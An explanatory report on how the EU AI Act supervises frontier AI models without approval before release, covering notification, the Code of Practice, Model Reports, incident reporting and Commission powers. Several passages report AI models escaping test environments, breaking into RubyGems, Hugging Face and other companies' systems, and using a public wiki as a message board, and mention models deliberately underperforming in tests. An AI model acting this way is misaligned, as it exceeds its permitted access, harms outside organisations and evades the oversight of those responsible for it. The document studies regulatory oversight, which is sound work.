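# Supervising frontier AI models under the EU AI Act without approval before release

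## What the Act requires of frontier model providers, and what it leaves out

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large trained networks, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, on which many of these products run. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that provide the most capable models. They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intrusion. They do not need permission to release a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can check their work, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require changes, have a model withdrawn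 from the market and impose fines.

### Which models, which companies, which moment

The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, which holds the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The strictest rules cover only a subset of these, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The same article defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, security, rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include cyber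 offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission, the criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

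"The most advanced models" is a yardstick that moves, so Article 51 adds a fixed number. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule a model with 200 billion parameters crosses the line after about 8.3 trillion tokens:

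6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Computation is a rough proxy for ability, since a company with better methods may reach the same ability with fewer operations. Designation exists partly for such cases. Computation is still useful because a developer can calculate it before anyone can measure what the finished model does. The Commission may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

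The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This covers both a company that sells access through its servers and one that lets anyone download the parameters for free.

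How far the duties apply to a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house is open to argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product that it sells. If the developer uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, the duties should not apply. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not themselves binding.

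National authorities supervise most AI systems. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) explains that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and enforces the rules for them. It does this through its AI Office, which is not an independent agency. The 60-member scientific panel advises the Office and can raise alerts.

### Four ways to control a product

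Governments control risky products in four main ways, which differ in who judges the product and when.

Under prior approval, no one may sell a product until an authority approves it. For medicines, a drug company submits its trial data and waits for authorisation from either a national authority or the European Commission, which acts on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

Under third-party certification, an independent body assesses the product in place of the authority. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, must obtain a certificate from a state-accredited testing organisation that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The state supervises the testing organisation but rarely examines the pacemaker itself.

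Under notification and self-assessment, a company judges its own product, notifies the authority and releases it. For example, a cosmetics firm in the EU commissions a safety assessment of a new face cream, enters the cream in an EU database and starts selling it. Inspectors may later ask for the firm's file on the cream.

Liability applies after harm has occurred and requires no check in advance. If a kettle with a faulty switch burns somebody, that person can sue the manufacturer, and the prospect of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to be careful.

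The choice between prior approval and notification matters most when the authority is slow. Under prior approval, as with medicines, the product stays off the market until the authority acts, and the company bears the cost of the delay. Under notification, as with face creams, the product is on sale in the meantime, and the public bears any risk it carries.

Like the rules for cosmetics, the Act's rules for models rely on notification and self-assessment, backed by strong powers of correction. They are stricter in one respect, which is that contact between company and authority begins earlier. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office has also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers,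 which are informal exchanges about how they assess and reduce risks. An official may well raise an objection in such a dialogue before a model is released, but the provider does not have to act on it or wait for the official's agreement before releasing the model.

The Act gives injured people no claim to compensation. A separate 2024 EU directive on defective products extends manufacturers' liability to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

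### The check that high-risk systems face

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment before sale. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan among these systems. The assessment demonstrates that a system meets legal requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Article 3 defines conformity assessment for high-risk systems only, and the chapter on models has no equivalent.

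The contrast is limited, because most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act do not involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that Marcelin describes as assessing systems before they enter the market. Under Article 43(2), reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 43*, providers of systems for education, recruitment, credit and several other fields check their own systems, a procedure called "internal control". Providers of biometric systems, which include face recognition at a distance and emotion recognition, may do the same if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If they have not, or if the standards do not exist, they need a notified body, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 43*. AI in products such as medical devices follows the certification rules of its own sector.

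The maker of a CV-sorting tool and the developer of a frontier model both assess their own products. The toolmaker must complete a fixed procedure, checking the tool against fixed requirements, before selling it. The model developer has a legal duty to evaluate and reduce risks, but needs no equivalent certificate or declaration to release the model.

An amendment of July 2026, known in Brussels as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sharpens the difference (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Its new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and bill the provider. The paragraph covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to a very large online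 platform or search engine, in both cases only where the law already requires an outside assessment. For systems built on a company's own model, that leaves little beyond biometrics, because the amendment excludes AI in regulated products from this group.

Suppose a company develops a frontier model and uses it to build an emotion-recognition product without applying the official standards. The AI Office will be responsible for having the product checked before sale, but not the model, even though the model may be able to help someone attack a power grid.

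General-purpose models are harder to certify than emotion-recognition products, which is a reasonable basis for treating the two differently. An assessor can check an emotion-recognition product against a list of requirements because the product has an intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the methods for finding its dangerous abilities are still changing. However, the difficulty of certifying models does not show that they need less checking than emotion-recognition software.

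### How the legislature arrived at this design in 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI by use, so a model with many uses had no clear category. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the legislature was still considering the proposal, and after that few politicians wanted to leave general-purpose models out.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with binding duties for "foundation models", the term used at the time. Before release, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, evaluate the model with the help of independent experts and register it in an EU database.

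The governments of France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper of November 2023, arguing that the EU should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. For foundation models, they proposed codes of conduct under which developers would publish descriptions of what their models can do and where they fail, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young developer that could be affected by regulation, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

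Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. The Parliament got binding duties, fines and a central enforcer, while the sceptical governments got a narrower scope, with light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones only for those with systemic risk. The compromise also kept codes, but as a way for providers to show that they obey the law rather than as a replacement for it.

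None of the three texts required developers to get a licence, so the Act was not a compromise in which one side gave up prior approval. The dispute was over whether developers should have enforceable duties at all, and even the Parliament's stricter version left the decision to release with the developer.

### Dates and the Code of Practice

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers over models began only on 2 August 2026. During the first year it could talk to providers but could not compel them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Commission confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For now, two models of similar ability can be subject to different rules because one came out in July 2025 and the other in September.

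The 2026 amendment did not change these dates, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its WSGR Data Advisor. It changed only one paragraph of the model chapter, Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. That chapter is in force and requires no check before sale. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which do include a compulsory check, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

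According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the delay was due to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, by Marcelin's count. The EU had set its dates before it had requirements to check against or people to do the checking, and a similar check on models before sale would need both.

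For models, the 2025 Code of Practice largely fills the role that standards would otherwise have. The Act states the duties in a few lines, and the Code details how a provider meets them, including by writing two main documents, a Framework for all its models and a Model Report for each release. Signing is voluntary. Article 55(2), in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard appears. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance. The article sets no waiting period while the Commission decides, so this requirement does not amount to a licence.

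According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not. Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The amendment's recitals state that a code grants no presumption of conformity, so the Commission may still find that a signatory has broken the law.

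The AI Office describes its informal dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Four articles, which the European Commission publishes in its online edition of the Act, contain the main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information that it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
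- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, if necessary with outside experts and access to source code, when the information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk.
- Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules or defies a request, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

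## Before release: notification and self-assessment

Before releasing a frontier model, a provider has to notify the Commission, write down how it judges risk, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision in a report. The Act sets a deadline for only the first of these steps. The other deadlines come from the Code's chapter on safety and security (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) and apply only to companies that have signed the Code.

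### Notification

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, which in practice usually means 10^25 operations, or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

For most frontier models, the second trigger applies before the first. Companies plan large training runs far ahead and allocate the computing capacity upfront, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. A company that has reserved enough chips for 3 × 10^25 operations knows before the run starts that it will pass the threshold, so its notification may be due before there is any model to test.

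The notification therefore contains little information about danger. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must include the information that shows the model meets the condition, and the provider may add arguments that the model should still be exempt from the strict rules. If a provider fails to notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model another way, it can designate the model.

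Notifications also become less useful as warnings as more of them arrive. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If it doesn't change, the notification of an unusually capable model may arrive among many for models well behind the frontier.

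### The Framework

The Framework sets out a provider's rules for all its models. It must describe when during development the provider runs quick tests, the tiers it uses for each risk, and the safeguards required once a model reaches each tier. For biological weapons, a provider might set one tier at models that speed up the work of a trained biologist and a higher one at models that enable a novice to produce a known pathogen. The Framework must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

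A signatory's own management must approve ("confirm") its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and no later than two weeks before release. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. The company must review the Framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that its rules are adequate, for example because of a serious incident. Companies that already have a Framework, as the established developers do, do not need to send anything new at this stage unless they change it.

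The Code is also meant to separate the people who judge a model from those who want to release it. A large company is presumed to meet this part of the Code if, among other things, it assigns risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development, and oversight to a board committee or similar body. The Commission evidently considers these provisions unclear, since in October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains how to interpret them and includes a detailed checklist.

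### Finding and testing the risks

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least once before release. The assessment begins with a list of risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also look for other risks, such as those to infrastructure or democratic processes, and decide which are systemic.

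For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a probability and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

A model's dangerous abilities are hard to measure, because a low score may only mean that the testing was poor. A model that fails to break into a server with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a code editor. The Code therefore requires "elicitation", meaning systematic work to find the most a model can do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

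The company must allow enough time for all this. The Code sets no minimum, but it gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

Outside evaluators who are independent of the company in finances and management must also test the model. There are two exceptions, one of which applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

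The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or one released before the Code appeared. The new model must not score higher than the older one on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors cannot use this exception, but a smaller or cheaper version may. It is less clear whether a company could release a series of slightly more capable models, using each exempted model as the reference for the next. A good argument against this is that a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and an exempted model has skipped part of it.

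Who counts as a qualified external evaluator is still unsettled. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The resulting report, published on 21 October, gives only the Office's current views. For now, the provider chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in its Model Report. The Code does not entitle any particular institution to test a model, so a company may leave out an experienced government tester and still comply. Anthropic, for instance, did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

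### The decision and the Model Report

The company then compares the test results with its own risk tiers. It must add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves or users get around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the only approval the procedure requires before a release, and it comes from someone who works for the company.

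The Model Report explains the decision to the AI Office. It describes the model and how the company has used it, including to develop other models. It justifies accepting each risk and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains the test results, an account of how the company obtained and scored them, the safeguards with their known limits, and any reports by outside evaluators that confidentiality rules allow the company to include. The company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

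The AI Office must have access to the report by the time of release. But if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification for the release and any developments that change the general risk landscape. It can leave out the test results, the sample outputs, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports, so the Office may lack most of the evidence for the company's conclusion for up to three weeks.

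After release, a company must update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, with some exceptions. Once management confirms an update, the company has five business days to pass it on. If the company itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment before users get the change, whether or not the changed version counts as a new model.

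### A calendar from threshold to release

Suppose a company new to frontier AI signs the Code. On Monday 4 January 2027 it decides to extend a training run, and the run passes 10^25 operations the same day. The company wants to release the model as soon as possible, and uses all of each period the rules allow.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the AI Office newly receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 4 January | Training passes the threshold | Nothing |
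| Mon 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission (two weeks) | Notification |
| Mon 1 February | The company begins its final tests | Nothing |
| Mon 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework (four weeks after notification, two weeks before release) | Nothing |
| Mon 22 February | Last day to share the Framework (five business days) | Framework |
| Fri 26 February | Testing ends after 20 business days; the company finds the risk acceptable | Nothing |
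| Mon 1 March | Release | Interim Model Report |
| Mon 22 March | Last day for the full Model Report (15 business days) | Test results, samples, safeguards, outside reports |

On release day, the Office has known about the model for six weeks and has had the Framework for one week. It receives the interim report that day, too late to read it before the release, and will not see the test results for another three weeks. If the company had sent its full report on 1 March, the Office would have had everything on release day, but no time to read it before the release.

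An established provider's schedule is different, but the result is similar. The Office already has its Framework, and its last Model Report had to outline how it planned to develop its models over the following six months. The notification may also be several months old. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. But a longer wait does not bring forward the deadline for the Model Report. Officials may know for half a year that a model is coming but learn how it performed only on the day of its release, unless the company volunteers its results or the Commission demands them.

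Regulators may know even less about a model from a company that has not signed the Code. Every provider must submit the notification, but the Act sets no deadline for a company to send in its risk assessment.

### What self-assessment can achieve, and how it fails

The company that builds a model can test it before anyone else, with full access, and can stop a release without having to justify the decision to anyone. Suppose alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, show a month before a planned release that a new model deceives users more often than its predecessor did. The company can stop the release the same day. A supervisor relying on the Model Report could not act that early, because the report is due only at release.

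Whether the company stops a release depends on its own standards and its willingness to accept a commercial loss. If it never places the model on the market, its Model Report never comes due, so the AI Office may receive less documentation about a model that failed its tests than about one that passed.

In self-assessment, the provider sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides when to stop testing, all with a strong interest in the outcome. A failure at each of these steps would leave different evidence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers this much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own.

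Suppose a company defines its second-highest tier for cyberattacks as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network, and forecasts in its Framework that a model will reach this tier in mid-2027. In May 2027, with a new model nearly ready, the company redefines the tier to require breaking into several such networks without human help, which puts the model below it. The AI Office could see this, since every Framework update must include a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. There may be a good reason for the change, such as a better understanding of the risk, but the timing would justify questions. If the tier had been too lenient from the start, there would be no change to notice. An official would have to compare the Framework with those of other companies, and the Code allows companies to define their tiers differently.

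A company's choice of tests and scoring methods can make the same model look more or less dangerous. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming that the model could have done the dangerous tasks it declined. This is the cautious choice, because counting refusals as failures would make the model look less capable, even though a user who got around the refusals would have access to the same abilities. The Model Report has to explain the scoring, and the sample outputs would probably include some refusals, so a careful reader could find out if a company had counted them as failures. It is harder to notice that a company never ran a test. The omission would be obvious for one of the four compulsory risks, but for any other risk the official would have to think of the missing test independently.

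If a company stopped testing too early, the first sign would be in its account of the resources given to the testers, which should reveal if they had eight days instead of 20. The results might also show it. If a model solved 10% of the tasks with one attempt, 25% with ten and 40% with a hundred, and the company stopped there, the report would not establish the limit of the model's ability. Outside evaluators may also complain in their own reports that they had too little time.

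More disclosure would not settle every case. OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment as a safeguard. That disclosure left open whether a company should release a model in that condition. Under the Code, the company decides by its own criteria, which the Commission can challenge only afterwards. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which such judgements arise, so that every provider has to explain the same choices and officials can see which company is the outlier. This would make lenient thresholds and weak tests easier to find, but officials would still have to look for them in a document that arrives on release day or later.

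### Do the duties reach a model that is not yet on the market?

Everything so far assumes that a provider has legal duties while it is still developing a model. Lawyers disagree about this, and events in 2026 made the disagreement matter in practice. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised part of its infrastructure. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies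 during a test.

The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Lawyers replied that testing falls under the Act's exemption for research.

The Act's definitions exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and define a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, concludes from these definitions that the duties in Chapter V apply only once a model is released. In Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, likewise describes the Act as "product legislation" and considers it unsettled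 what the Office may do about a model that has not left the test phase.

The European Commission takes a broader view. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of that run until the model is retired.

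Article 52 supports the Commission's position. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, which may be before training begins. This early notification would have little purpose if a model in development were not a general-purpose AI model. The Code also supports this position, although it cannot extend the law. It has a section on protecting the parameters of unreleased models, recommends isolating models in closed environments so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere, and makes decisions to continue development and to release depend on acceptable risk.

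These provisions can still be reconciled with the lawyers' reading, because product law often requires a manufacturer to have done certain work by the time it sells something. A toymaker that skips a safety test, for example, commits no offence until the toy goes on sale. On this view, a provider must be able to show on release day that it assessed the model's risks throughout development, but an escape during testing does not breach the Act when it happens. If the provider never releases the model, it may never breach the Act.

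The Commission has the better argument for models headed for the market. A duty to manage risk across a model's whole life makes little sense if it leaves out the most dangerous part of development, and the Act's early notification rule shows that the legislature wanted supervision to begin before release. But the exclusion in the definition is explicit, and only the EU's courts can settle what it means.

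The case is harder for a model that stays inside the company. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that, under the guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential for a product or service offered to others or affects people's rights. A model that writes much of the training material for a company's next commercial model might qualify, but a research model that exists only to be tested probably would not. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads Recital 97 as denying models with systemic risk the exception for purely internal use. But that exception belongs to a rule about models that a company has built into its own products, so it does not clearly cover a model that is in no product.

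Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests a different boundary. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", so he argues that internal deployment brings a system within the law unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. Testing and development before internal deployment would remain outside the law. This reading would cover a model that a company's European staff use as an everyday coding assistant. It would not clearly cover the July incident, in which the models were undergoing an evaluation. A company could also try to avoid the rule by keeping the system out of its European offices.

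The dispute also affects which incidents the authorities hear about. At any point in a model's life, the Code requires a company to file an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not file a required report on the RubyGems incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents.

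Even if the Commission wins the argument about duties, its strongest powers are poorly suited to unreleased models. It can have a model withdrawn from the market, but a model in a test environment is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to an incident by saying it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators specify safeguards for future tests, such as no internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. The Commission would have some leverage to demand these safeguards because the companies concerned also sell models in the EU. In addition, a signatory's Framework must take account of models in development as well as released ones.

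### Can the Commission test a model before release?

When the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web, said that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This is a defensible reading of what the law may allow. Article 92 permits an evaluation when information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, and neither condition mentions release. If the duties begin with pre-training, as the Commission maintains, the Office can in principle test a model that is still in development, but it has to wait until release if the lawyers who rely on the research exemption are right.

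The statement is misleading as a description of what happens to a new model. The Act does not provide for routine testing before release, and a provider does not have to postpone a release because the Office wants to run a test. The practical obstacles are also large. In the calendar above, the Office learns of the model on 18 January and has until 1 March to request documents, find them insufficient or identify a systemic risk, obtain access and run its tests. The company sets aside 20 of the 30 business days in that period for testing alone, and it already has full access to the model and staff who know it.

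## Obtaining documents and information

The AI Office cannot watch every model closely, so it depends on reports of possible problems from providers, companies that build on their models, whistleblowers, a panel of scientists and sometimes the press. When it suspects a problem, it can talk to the provider informally or send a formal request that the provider has to answer. In both cases, most of the information it gets is the provider's own account.

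### Incident reports

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". For signatories, the Code sets a deadline that depends on the harm:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
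| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If a model's actions cut off a city's electricity on 1 March, and the developer connects the blackout with its model on 20 March, the report is due on 22 March. A company that monitors its models badly will therefore tend to find out, and report, later.

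The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm and how the company has responded. The analysis of the cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Companies that have not signed the Code must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but have no specific deadlines. They can also more easily dispute what they must report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

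Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has reported an incident on time. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case from September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

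The attack on RubyGems is a clearer failure. OpenAI filed no report on it, and researchers made it public on 11 September, at least 103 days after it happened.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and scientists

Article 89 gives companies that build AI systems on someone else's model the right to complain about the model's provider. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for believing that the provider broke them, according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. If such a complaint leads to formal proceedings, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the Commission to let the complainant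 comment before it closes them.

Members of the public can complain through a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. If a frontier model broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could not use this tool to complain that the developer had neglected its risk assessment. It could use the channel for downstream providers only if it also provided an AI system built on one of that developer's models. It could still write to the AI Office, but it would have no right to comment before the Commission closed the case.

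A company with the right to complain may hesitate to use it, because its product depends on the provider it would be accusing. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. But if the case reaches preliminary findings, named outside lawyers and experts working for the accused provider can in principle see the whole unredacted file under the procedural regulation. They are not allowed to show the documents to their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

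People who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool, which a Finnish lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes as secure and anonymous. The tool may be the only way for the Office to learn of something that no document reveals, such as a worrying test result that a company left out of its Model Report. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but it may do little to protect an engineer employed in California.

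The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must explain the panel's reasons, and may include information the panel has gathered itself. A majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

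After an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then choose whether to use its powers (ai-act-law.eu). The panel cannot question a provider directly, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf.

In July 2025 the Commission expected these alerts to be important during the year before it had full powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself, but no alert. An alert would have added little by then, because the incidents had been in the news since July. The procedure is better suited to dangers that only specialists would notice, such as a model trained below the threshold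 that turns out to match the most advanced ones.

A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), states that the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative or when national market surveillance authorities ask it to. The Office can therefore start an inquiry without an alert or a complaint, for example in response to a newspaper article.

### Three ways to question a provider

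Once the Office has a question, it can choose between two kinds of conversation and a formal request.

| | Technical compliance dialogue | Structured dialogue | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must hand over | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Documents the Act requires, and anything else needed to assess compliance |
| Risk of a false or incomplete answer | Loss of trust, then a formal request | Loss of trust, then a formal request | A fine |
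| Who sets the deadline | Both sides, informally | Both sides, informally | The Commission, in the request |
| How to extend it | By agreement | By agreement | By a reasoned application before the deadline |

The technical compliance dialogue is a practice of the AI Office and does not appear in the Act. The Act does require providers to cooperate with the Commission, so a company that refuses to talk takes some legal risk. But the fine for incorrect information applies to answers under Article 91, not to misleading answers given in a meeting.

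Under Article 91(2) of the Act, the Office may start a structured dialogue with a provider before it sends a request for information. This can help officials who do not yet know which documents exist and would otherwise ask for the wrong ones. An invitation to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, so a provider cannot easily escape a fine by prolonging the dialogue. The period can restart several times, but in general the Commission loses the power to fine after ten years.

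A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write, according to the European Commission's text of the article. If the Commission closes formal proceedings based on a false answer, it can reopen them.

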